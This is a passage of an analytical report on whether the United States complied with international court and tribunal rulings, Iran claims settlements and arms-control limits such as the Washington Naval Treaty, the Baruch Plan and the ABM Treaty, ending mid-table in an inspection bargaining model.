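Bush's memorandum failed too, because only an act of Congress could require state courts to hold the reviews. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but urged Texas to comply anyway, since a hearing would be a small burden on the state and refusing would hurt the whole country.

Mexico went back to the Court, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while the Court considered Mexico's new request. Texas executed him on August 5. In January 2009 the judges unanimously found that the United States had violated their order. Texas executed five more of the 51 men between 2011 and 2018, including Roberto Moreno Ramos. Moreno Ramos, Torres and César Fierro were the three prisoners whom the Court had singled out because they had run out of appeals. Fierro left prison in 2020 after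 a Texas court threw out his death sentence because of flawed jury instructions, an issue unrelated to the Avena ruling.

### Did Washington try to comply?

The State Department maintains that the federal government did what it could. In a 2007 speech in The Hague, John Bellinger, its legal adviser under Bush, defended the administration's record by citing the president's decision to side with the international court against Texas, his home state, in a death penalty case. After the Supreme Court ruled against Bush, the secretary of state and the attorney general wrote to the governor of Texas asking for his help. In 2011 the Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García while Congress considered a bill providing for the reviews. The justices refused, five to four.

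Critics reply that Mexico's treaty was with the United States, and that a country cannot use its internal division of powers to excuse breaking a treaty. They also point out that Bush never asked Congress for legislation, the one measure that would clearly have worked. A House member introduced a bill in 2008 without Bush's backing. The Obama administration supported a bill, but Congress never passed one.

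The State Department is mostly right about Bush's motives, because he gained nothing at home by arguing against Texas on behalf of convicted murderers. But the critics are right that the country did not comply. Congress could have required reviews at any time in the 14 years between the ruling and the 2018 execution. The withdrawal from the protocol also weakens Bush's record, because he offered to comply with one judgment while making sure that no similar case could follow.

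### Compensation for Iranian companies

In 1996 Congress let victims of terrorism sue governments that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, and later laws let victims who won collect from Iranian state-owned companies. Iran sued the United States at the Court in 2016 under the Treaty of Amity, a 1955 agreement that protects each country's companies in the other. Most of the money at stake was in bonds worth about $1.75 billion that belonged to Iran's central bank. The US Supreme Court had awarded the bonds to survivors and families of victims of attacks such as the 1983 Beirut bombing.

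The International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023) explains why Iran lost the part of the case about its central bank. The treaty protected companies, and the judges decided by ten votes to five that a central bank managing its reserves was not acting as one. They ruled for Iran on state-owned companies, by twelve votes to three on the main point. American courts had used these companies' property to pay judgments in lawsuits over attacks. The companies could not take part in the lawsuits and did not appear to have been involved in the attacks.

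The United States also defended a 2012 order freezing Iranian assets as necessary for its security. The judges allowed it some discretion but required more than its assertion, much as the WTO panels on steel and aluminum had. The Court decided by 13 votes to two that Iran was entitled to compensation. The New Arab's *International Court of Justice rejects Iran bid for bank funds frozen* reported that both governments called the result a victory.

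The Court did not tell the United States to stop using the laws, because the treaty was no longer in force. The Trump administration had announced its withdrawal on October 3, 2018, and the treaty ended a year later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran to Open UN Fight to Free Billions Frozen in US* connects the withdrawal to a second Iranian case, over the sanctions that Trump reimposed after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. On the day of the announcement, the Court had ordered the United States to let humanitarian goods such as food and medicine reach Iran. The administration replied that its sanctions already exempted those goods. That day the administration also left the protocol on disputes about diplomatic relations, days after the Palestinians had used the protocol to sue over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem.

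The Court gave the two governments until March 2025 to agree on compensation for the companies, and they did not. It then set deadlines of November 25, 2026, for Iran's written claim and August 25, 2027, for the American reply, according to Fakti's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions* (2026). The United States had asked for nine months to prepare because its legal team had changed. The request is some evidence that it intends to contest the amount in court, rather than boycott the compensation stage as it did in Nicaragua's case, but it may still refuse to pay.

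The sanctions case is also unfinished. The Court decided in 2021 that it could hear the case, and Iran wanted ten months to answer the American written defense (International Court of Justice, 2022). In 2026 Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* listed both cases as still before the Court. If the judges follow their reasoning from 2023, Iran could win compensation in the sanctions case but not an order to lift the sanctions.

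### What compliance depended on

| Judgment | Source of jurisdiction | Who could comply | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf of Maine, 1984 | Special agreement | Federal government | Both countries kept the boundary |
| Nicaragua, 1986 | General acceptance and a 1956 treaty | President and Congress | United States refused |
| LaGrand, 2001 | Consular protocol | State courts or Congress | More police training; default rule unchanged |
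| Avena, 2004 | Consular protocol | State courts or Congress | Oklahoma ordered a hearing; Texas executed six men |
| Certain Iranian Assets, 2023 | 1955 treaty | Federal government | No agreement on compensation |

The record fits the idea that the United States obeys when it has consented to the particular case, but only the Gulf of Maine judgment rested on a special agreement. In that case, the United States and Canada, a friendly neighbor, had chosen the question and largely chosen the judges, so the effect of consent is hard to separate from the effects of these other conditions. The selection effect is also strongest when governments consent case by case.

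Low stakes are a weaker explanation for when the United States complied. The reviews ordered in the Avena case would have required very little, and a judge could have held one and left the sentence as it was. The United States accepted the sea boundary even though it affected fishermen's incomes and access to possible oil. The obstacle in Texas was political, since state officials gained nothing by reopening notorious murder cases at the request of a foreign court.

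Which level of government had to act best explains the outcome of the Avena case. President George W. Bush wanted to comply but lacked the power to make Texas do so, and Congress, which also tended to slow compliance with WTO rulings, did not help him. Oklahoma complied because its own court and governor chose to. But this explanation fails for Nicaragua, where Reagan could have ended American support for the contras himself and did not want to. Federal control makes compliance possible but does not make it likely, and the Court has no penalty it can use to change a president's mind.

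The United States' withdrawals count against it under the third test, even though they were lawful. The country ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction during Nicaragua's case, and left the consular protocol after Mexico's case, the Treaty of Amity after Iran sued, and the diplomatic protocol after the Palestinians sued. None of these exits canceled a judgment or removed a case that another government had already filed. But because the United States had left the Treaty of Amity, the court did not order it to stop taking the Iranian companies' property.

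## Paying awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Iran is still waiting for compensation from its 2023 victory at the International Court of Justice, but it has collected about $2.3 billion from the United States through the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which is also in The Hague. The two governments created the tribunal in 1981 to help end the hostage crisis. It still has cases to decide, although the two countries have had no diplomatic relations since then and fought a war in 2026.

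### Hostages for frozen money

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and 52 Americans remained hostages for 444 days. Ten days after the seizure, President Carter froze all the Iranian government assets he could reach, including deposits at American banks' branches abroad. American companies sued Iran in the United States, many over unpaid bills or seized property, and persuaded judges to reserve some of the frozen assets for them.

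The United States and Iran reached the Algiers Accords on January 19, 1981, through Algerian officials who went between the two delegations, which never met. Charles Brower, an American lawyer who became a judge on the tribunal in 1983, told Boza in *Perspectives on the Iran-US Claims Tribunal after 40 Years* that the deal basically returned the hostages to the United States and Iran's money to Iran. In one of the two main texts, the Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981), the United States promised to restore Iran's finances, as far as possible, to what they had been before it froze Iranian assets. It also promised to end the lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to binding arbitration. Iran released the hostages on January 20.

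Iran received only part of its money in cash. About $3.7 billion went to repay bank loans (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986), and more went into an account to pay American claimants. The Accords also hurt some Americans. Companies had to give up their lawsuits and their hold on the frozen assets. The hostages could not claim anything for their seizure and detention, because the two governments excluded those claims from the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

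Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, had already won in federal court and secured a hold on Iranian funds. It sued the treasury secretary, Donald Regan, to preserve its claim. According to Brower, the negotiators had expected such a challenge and allowed six months for it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on July 2, 1981, eight days after hearing the arguments. It held that an emergency powers law let the president cancel the holds and transfer the assets, and that Congress's long tolerance of such settlements let him suspend the lawsuits. The Constitutional Law Reporter (2019) notes that the justices tried to confine their decision to the facts of the case. Even so, the decision removed the kind of domestic obstacle that later stopped President Bush from carrying out the Avena judgment.

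### Who pays when each side wins

Under the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981), Iran and the United States each appoint three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. Panels of three heard claims by citizens and companies, and all nine members hear the remaining disputes between the governments. The private claims, and claims over contracts between the two governments, had to reach the tribunal by January 19, 1982, but either government can complain at any time that the other has broken the Accords. The tribunal's jurisdiction is compulsory, and the declaration has no withdrawal clause like those the United States used to leave other agreements after it was sued.

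American winners, unlike Iranian ones, were paid from a security account that held Iranian money. Under the terms recorded by the Government of Algeria (1981), half of certain returning Iranian assets went into the account until it reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account was at a Dutch bank in the name of Algeria's central bank, so American winners could collect each award without Iran's cooperation.

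Iran has no equivalent account to draw on. When it wins an award against the United States, it depends on the US Treasury to pay, though it can also try to enforce the award in any country's courts. If it wins a counterclaim against an American company, it has to collect from the company. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an award against the manufacturer Avco because it thought the company had not had a fair chance to present its evidence. The tribunal ruled in 1998 that the United States had breached the Accords by refusing enforcement and owed Iran the money itself.

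Americans have received more than $2.5 billion in awards and settlements, according to Grosh (2016), a State Department lawyer who had worked on tribunal cases for nearly 30 years. Daily Sabah (2016) reported that Secretary of State John Kerry said the tribunal had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years. Brower puts the number of cases at about 4,000. Many of the claims were small, and in 1990 Iran paid a lump sum for those under $250,000, which an American commission divided among the claimants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* shows that the commission approved 1,066 of 3,066 claims. Successful claimants received the full principal, about $42 million in all, but only 35 percent of the interest.

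The main payments to Iran were:

| Year | What it was for | Amount | How it was decided | Where the money came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Military spare parts | $7.5 million | Settlement | US government |
| 1990 | Part of Iran's arms trust fund | $200 million | Settlement | Iran's own deposits |
| 1991 | Military equipment Iran already owned | $278 million | Settlement | US government |
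| 1996 | Group of tribunal claims | $70 million | Settlement | Partly an escrow account |
| 2016 | Rest of the trust fund | $400 million | Settlement | Iran's own deposits |
| 2016 | Interest on the trust fund | $1.31 billion | Settlement | US government |
| 2023 | Property not returned in 1981 | $43 million | Award | US government |

About $1.6 billion of the total came from the US government, and the rest was mostly Iran's own money. Nearly all of it followed settlements rather than adverse rulings, so it is less direct evidence of compliance than the total suggests. But Grosh says Washington settled the arms claims when important hearings or decisions were close. Washington probably would not have paid this much to a hostile government without the prospect of a binding award.

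The United States could also pay without a new law. Congress has permanently funded the Judgment Fund, which pays judgments and settlements against the United States that have no other funding. The attorney general only has to certify that a settlement is in the country's interest. In the WTO and consular cases, by contrast, compliance often stalled because it needed action by Congress or a state.

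### The weapons Iran had paid for

Before the revolution, Iran bought American weapons by putting money into a trust fund, from which the United States paid the manufacturers. By early 1979 Iran was struggling to keep up payments on more than 1,000 contracts. In a memorandum that February, the two governments agreed to cancel many orders. More than $10 billion of undelivered purchases were canceled or reduced, according to Maloney (2016), and the unspent money was supposed to go into an interest-bearing account. The hostage crisis stopped this work, and in 1982 Iran filed a claim covering 1,126 contracts.

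The 1991 settlement concerned equipment that Iran owned but the United States would not let it have. American law allowed the government to block weapons exports, and the Accords did not override that law. But in 1988 the tribunal held that the Accords implicitly required the United States to compensate Iran for military property it kept. The two governments settled three years later for $278 million. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) describes a continuing dispute over this obligation and notes that Iran won no compensation in Case B61, another claim over blocked military exports. The United States therefore had a reasonable chance of winning some of these cases, so the 1991 payment cannot have been a mere formality.

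### The $1.7 billion settlement of January 2016

The trust fund originally held about $600 million, and the 1990 settlement returned $200 million of it. In 2015 Iran pressed for hearings on the remaining $400 million and on interest since 1979. The United States agreed to return the principal and pay about $1.31 billion in interest. Administration officials told a House subcommittee in September 2016, eight months after the settlement, that losing the case could have cost billions more. They would not explain how they arrived at the figure, because Iran could use the explanation in its remaining arms claims.

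A rough calculation helps test whether it was a bargain. If r is the annual interest rate, compounded over 37 years, then

400 × (1 + r)³⁷ = 1,710,

where the amounts are in millions of dollars. This gives a rate of about 4 percent. At 6 percent, Iran would have received almost $3.5 billion, and interest rates were above 10 percent for part of the early 1980s. But with simple interest, which does not earn further interest, the settlement works out at almost 9 percent a year, which looks much less favorable to the United States. The agreement to use an interest-bearing account supports compounding, so the administration's case is plausible but depends on what the tribunal would have decided.

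According to Ahern (2016), a Treasury lawyer, the $400 million went to a European bank, which converted it into foreign currency, and the cash then went to Geneva. On January 17 American officials handed it to an official of Iran's central bank. The interest followed in banknotes on January 22 and February 5. Sanctions had cut Iran off from most international banking, and Ahern said cash was the most reliable way to pay. The Treasury's system could not process a claim of $100 million or more, so officials split the interest into 13 claims of $99,999,999.99 and one for the remainder.

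Iran released several American prisoners on the same weekend as the first payment, and Republicans in Congress called the money a ransom. The sanctions lawyer Lorber (2016) described the $400 million as tied to the prisoners' release at the subcommittee's hearing, *Fueling Terror*. At another hearing, a member of Congress accused President Obama of ignoring his own Justice Department's advice and pointed to boasts by Iranian commanders (transcript, U.S. House of Representatives).

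The administration replied that it had negotiated the two deals separately and that each made sense on its own. It said the United States had granted clemency to seven people and dropped charges against 14 others in exchange for the prisoners. McCord (2016), of the Justice Department, said the attorney general had approved the settlement because it cost much less than the United States might lose at the tribunal. McCord's explanation answered the charge that the money was a gift, but not the complaint about timing.

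Backemeyer (2016), a State Department official, admitted that American officials paused the $400 million payment when they could not find the wife and mother of one prisoner, the journalist Jason Rezaian. Both women were supposed to leave Iran with him, and the officials held the payment until they had located them. The United States was therefore using the payment as leverage, even though the principal was Iran's money and the claim was decades old. The critics were right that the payment and the release were connected, but "ransom" is a misleading description of the debt.

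### Late payments on both sides

Iran did not always keep the security account at the required minimum of $500 million. In September 1993 the United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that the balance had fallen below that level. Iran argued in 1999 that only two private American claims remained and that the account already held enough to pay them. The United States answered that it also had a counterclaim worth well over $500 million. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. Iran had a fair practical point about the private claims, but the minimum set by the Accords did not fall as cases ended. Part of the $70 million settlement of 1996 had gone into the same account, under terms recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), so some of the money owed to Iran became security for claims against it.

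The United States was slow to return Iranian property other than weapons. In 1992 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled against Treasury regulations that had kept some of it in the United States. In March 2020 the Tribunal awarded Iran $29.1 million and ordered the return of several properties within four months, according to the American Society of International Law. Iran's official news agency announced in October 2023 that the United States had paid $43 million, as reported in Xinhua's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023). The difference is presumably interest.

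This small payment is better evidence under the third test than the much larger one in 2016, because the United States paid after losing and while its relations with Iran were terrible. But it paid 42 years after promising to return the property and more than three years after the award.

### The tribunal after the war of 2026

The private claims are finished. Doughty Street Chambers explained in May 2026 that the remaining cases are mostly contract disputes between the two governments, above all Iran's arms claims, along with a few complaints about violations of the Accords. The contracts are so numerous that the judges have been working from a sample. Brower suggested in 2023 that one settlement might end all the contract cases.

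In February 2026 Iran registered a case, A-34, over what it called American violations during the 12-day war of June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The New Region reports that Iran wants an order to stop American interference, guarantees against a repeat, and full compensation. The complaint also covers economic sanctions and threats of force, according to Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026).

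The tribunal remained open after a second war, which began on February 28 and stopped in early April. Its older cases were still pending in May, and Iran may try to add the newer attacks to its claim.

In Case A-34, Iran relies on an American pledge in the Accords "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs." In a similar case from 1996, A-30, the United States argued that this pledge was a political commitment with no legal force, and that it did not cover international security anyway. The wording gives some support to the first argument, because the pledge describes American "policy" rather than forbidding particular acts. But the Accords also let either side take disputes over any of their provisions to the tribunal. Doughty Street Chambers thinks the second argument would be harder to make if Iran could show that the United States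 was seeking regime change. The tribunal has not decided A-30 after 30 years, so a ruling on A-34 is probably a long way off.

In November 2026 an Iranian judicial official said Iran had won more than $290 billion in judgments against the United States and had already enforced some of them, according to Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026). These judgments came from Iranian courts, not the tribunal, so the Accords do not require the United States to pay them.

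## Limits the United States accepted or offered while it was ahead

The realist account of exemptionalism is harder to apply to limits that the United States accepted, or offered to accept, while it was ahead. It can explain the Iran claims tribunal and the nuclear arms treaties, because in both cases the other side had something Washington badly needed. The United States agreed to the tribunal to free hostages, and it signed the treaties with a rival that could destroy it.

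A country can be ahead by having more of a weapon, by being able to build more of it, or by being stronger overall. A freeze favors a country that already has more weapons. It hurts a country that could outbuild its rivals, because it gives up the weapons it would have had in a few years. A country that is only stronger overall may lose little from a limit on one weapon, since it can spend the money on others.

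| Agreement or offer | US lead in the weapon? | In capacity to build more? | Overall? | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No; Britain had more tonnage | Yes | Yes, in wealth | Expired 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, a monopoly | Yes, but for a few years at most | Yes, though weaker on the ground in Europe | Never adopted |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No weapons there to limit | Probably | Yes | In force |
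| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, except in the largest bombs | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No; only Moscow had a working system | Yes, in technology | Yes, but shrinking | US withdrew 2002 |

### Scrapping battleships

In 1916 the United States began a huge program of battleships and battle cruisers, and it kept building them after the First World War. President Warren Harding wanted to finish the program. Congress forced him to negotiate instead, according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by John Maurer of the Naval War College, in The National Interest. Senator William Borah proposed inviting Britain and Japan to talks on naval cuts, and the Senate agreed unanimously, according to a question in the British Parliament recorded in Hansard (1921).

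At the opening of the Washington conference on November 12, 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the ships each navy should scrap. The United States would give up 15 new capital ships, some more than 80 percent finished, on which it had already spent over $330 million, according to his speech in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). It would also scrap 15 older battleships, bringing the total to 845,740 tons (The Spectator, *The Washington Conference*).

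The treaty signed in February 1922 capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years. Japan kept one new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped, and in exchange the United States could finish two of its own and Britain could build two. In the end, the United States gave up 13 unfinished ships and 15 old ones, with two more old ones to follow, according to HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). It turned two of the unfinished ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. In 1924 the Navy sank another, the battleship Washington, which was about three-quarters complete.

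The figures in the treaty and in Hughes's proposal make it possible to estimate what the three largest navies would have had if they had finished the ships they had already started paying for:

| | Tons kept at first under the treaty | Other new ships partly paid for | Total without a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 500,650 | 618,000 | 1,118,650 |
| Britain | 580,450 | 172,000 | 752,450 |
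| Japan | 301,320 | 254,300 | 555,620 |

Without the treaty, the ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan would have been roughly 5:3.4:2.5. The treaty set it at 5:5:3, so the United States accepted a weaker position against both rivals than it could have achieved by building. This comparison somewhat overstates the sacrifice, because Japan had planned eight more ships and Britain might have ordered more too. But neither could easily afford a race. The British economy shrank by almost 10 percent in 1921, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy.

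It is less certain that Congress would have paid to finish the American ships. In February 1921 the House voted to fund them and defeated an amendment that would have withheld the money until Harding called a disarmament conference, according to the Press Association's *Naval Armaments*. Borah's success three months later suggests that support was weakening. Harding told a journalist privately that if the others refused to agree and "it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, expected Britain and Japan to refuse and take the blame. Some American hard-liners hoped for a similar outcome from their inspection proposals in 1987.

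Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. During the talks, a secret American office in New York, headed by the code-breaker Herbert Yardley, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says the telegrams were of mixed value, since some translations arrived after the news was in the papers, but that they helped move Japan to its minimum. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, argues that they mostly confirmed a plan Hughes had already made. That is convincing for the offer to scrap ships, which Hughes announced on the first day, but less so for his refusal to go above 60 percent, where knowing Japan's real limit would have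 helped him most.

In return for accepting 60 percent, Japan got a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific, including the American territories of Guam and the Philippines. Hughes agreed because he believed Congress would never pay for big bases there in peacetime. By the standard of depth, the freeze therefore required little change from the United States, although it left Japan the strongest navy in the western Pacific.

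The treaty had no inspections. Governments only had to tell one another the names, dates and dimensions of their new ships. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. American officials also feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines. The British Admiralty said in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It was right about the number, but after the treaty expired, Japan largely hid the power of the guns on its huge new Yamato-class battleships from American and British intelligence.

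Japan's naval leaders resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The United States observed the limit on capital ships until then, and had destroyed modern ships that it could have finished. The treaty is therefore good evidence under the first and third tests, but weaker evidence under the second because nobody could inspect American shipyards from the inside.

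### Offering to give up the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. This would have made cheating easier to recognize, because any national plant doing work reserved for the authority would be a violation in itself.

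The United States promised to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after the controls were working and governments had agreed on punishments for violations. Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gave no dates and left the stages to be set in the authority's future charter. The promise also depended on American "constitutional processes," which presumably meant a vote in the Senate.

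One of the authority's first jobs would have been to survey the world's uranium, which required access to Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open up, and probably give up its own bomb project, while the United States still had bombs. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The United States would therefore have had to give up its bombs before controls were agreed.

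Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto punishments for violations. The United States would have lost its veto too, but it had more allies in the United Nations than the Soviet Union did. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, attributes the plan's failure to two disputes: the United States, having sent much of its army home, would not give up the bomb without adequate controls while Soviet troops were in Europe, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. When the commission voted on the plan on December 31, 1946, the Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

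Different terms might not have changed the result. Soviet documents described in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. They were also rushing to build their own bomb.

The United States seems to have been motivated partly by fear of losing its lead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science for the government, warned in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, slightly later than they had predicted.

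The Baruch Plan is weak evidence that the United States would accept limits while ahead, because the Soviet Union rejected it and the United States never had to carry it out or get it through the Senate. The United States kept building bombs during the talks and exploded one at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Still, Baruch offered far more than the United States has accepted since, including in the 1977 safeguards agreement, because the international authority he proposed would have run the most sensitive nuclear plants itself.

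### Open inspection in Antarctica

The United States once accepted inspection of anything at any time, but only in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries including the Soviet Union signed in Washington in December 1959, bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Members active there can send observers to any station at any time, with complete freedom of access, and can inspect ships and planes that are loading or unloading. The United States began inspecting under the treaty in 1964, and other countries have inspected American stations.

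The United States had more ships and aircraft for polar work than most of its rivals and could probably have built bases in Antarctica faster. But it had little military use for them, so it gave up little by accepting the Antarctic Treaty's ban on military bases. It also kept the right to claim territory later. American stations in Antarctica held few secrets, so Washington could accept a kind of inspection there that it refused at missile plants in 1987. The treaty has no end date and has lasted longer than any of the American nuclear arms treaties with Moscow, but this may be mostly because no country has badly wanted to break it.

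### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and had conducted more tests. The two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, but seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They also disagreed over how inspections would work.

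Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A hypothetical calculation supports him. Suppose seismographs record 50 suspicious tremors in a year and three of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose seven sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one of the tests is

P = 1 − C(47, 7) / C(50, 7) ≈ 0.37.

With three inspections, the chance of detecting the cheating is about 0.17. Seven inspections are better but would still miss it most of the time. Good intelligence about where to look would improve both figures and might matter more than the number of inspections.

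The governments never closed the gap. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. This suited the United States, which had much more experience with underground testing. But the Soviet Union had tested much larger bombs, and some senators worried that the treaty would preserve that lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on the condition that underground testing continue vigorously. The United States then carried out hundreds more tests before stopping in 1992.

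The treaty therefore did fairly little to limit weapons development, although it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public. In the talks on a full ban, the United States had asked for more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow, not for an exemption from them. It came closer to exempting itself in 1999, when the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on all nuclear tests, with inspections, that the United States had helped negotiate.

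### Giving up most missile defenses

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole countries against long-range missiles. Each could have two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. The aim was to preserve mutual vulnerability, in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. If one side built a good defense, the other would have reason to build more missiles to get through it.

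The Soviet Union had a working missile defense system around Moscow, and the United States did not yet have one. But American radars and interceptors were more advanced, so the United States was giving up a technological lead. In return it wanted to slow the growth of the Soviet missile force, which had overtaken its own in number of launchers. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers on both sides for five years. Neither agreement used inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that a similar American proposal for a missile freeze had failed in 1964 mainly because satellites were not yet good enough to check compliance.

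The United States might not have built a nationwide defense even without the treaty. Its planned system survived a tied Senate vote in 1969, and in 1976 the country closed the one site it had built, in North Dakota, months after the site became fully operational. The treaty became more of a burden in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan wanted to develop defenses in space. The Soviet Union also violated the treaty that decade by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and admitted the violation in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty despite the violation, which counts in its favor under the third test.

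President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. He wanted missile defenses against countries such as North Korea, and the treaty would have prevented them. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal was lawful, but the United States left because the limit had become inconvenient, at a time when Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences.

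### Why a leader would agree

Critics usually suspect the country that is ahead of trying to freeze its advantage. That explains the 1963 test ban well, and it was a reasonable suspicion about the Baruch Plan. Even after disposing of its bombs, the United States would have had people who knew how to make them, while the Soviet Union had never tested one. But it does not explain the naval treaty, which gave Britain equality and Japan a better ratio than either was likely to achieve by building.

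The desire to save money explains the naval treaty better, and it also contributed to the ABM Treaty. In both cases, members of Congress doubted that the weapons were worth the cost. The agreements were therefore less of a sacrifice than they look, but they were still real commitments, because they would have applied even if those doubts had faded within a few years.

A leader that expects its rivals to catch up has a reason to bargain early, as Bush and Conant saw in 1944. Daley, writing about AI, argues that a leader that expects a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. In 1972 Washington had two reasons to bargain, since its lead in defensive technology might not last and the Soviet missile force was still growing.

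The wish to look legitimate is harder to separate from the other motives because it is so easy to claim. It probably mattered most in Antarctica, where the United States wanted other countries to accept the same rules and gave up little itself. It also influenced the naval and atomic proposals, which other governments would have been blamed for refusing. Hughes's offer is much better evidence of willingness to accept limits than Baruch's, because the other governments accepted it and the United States then destroyed the ships.

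Realists predict that a stronger America accepts less constraint. The ABM withdrawal fits that prediction well. The naval treaty does not, and neither does the complete ban on chemical weapons, which the United States joined in 1997 at the height of its power. In both cases where the prediction fails, though, many American politicians already doubted that the weapons were worth keeping. None of the limits the United States actually accepted while it was ahead required it to give up a weapon that both its military and Congress were determined to have.

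## Which conditions made acceptance possible

Doubts about a weapon's value can explain why the United States gave it up, but not why it let foreigners in to check. Coe and Vaynman approach inspection by asking why two governments rarely agree on the outcome an arms race would produce, when in principle they could do so and save the money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a government that wants to prove its honesty can open its bases and factories. In their view, it often refuses to do so because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses an adversary can exploit.

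### When inspections can support a deal

The model has a host country, which could arm in secret, and a rival, which wants to stop it. In each round the rival proposes how to divide whatever they are disputing, and the host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm. The rival can respond to arming with an arms race or a war. Under a deal, the host stays unarmed in return for better terms, which it loses if the rival catches it cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both countries can arm.

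A deal has to make cheating unprofitable for the host. Let p be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, d the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt, and S what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race. Let G be the host's gain from success, compared with getting caught, and c the cost of trying, adjusted because the host pays it before seeing any benefit. Cheating does not pay if

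[p + (1 − p)d]S ≥ pG − c.

The left side is what the host risks by making an attempt, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The host loses the savings if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it.

Both governments must also prefer the deal to walking out. Let R be what the rival could get by starting an arms race with the help of what its inspectors have learned. Let E be what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If V is the value of everything in dispute, the deal needs

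R + E ≤ V.

Suppose V is 100. An arms race would leave the rival with 50 and the host with 40, so avoiding it saves 10. One round of arming reduces the host's payoff by 4 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and success would raise the host's 40 to 80. With satellites and spies alone, the rival detects a failed attempt 10 percent of the time. Inspectors raise this to 50 percent, but they also learn secrets that would help the rival in a race.

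| | No inspectors | Inspectors learn few secrets | Inspectors learn many secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
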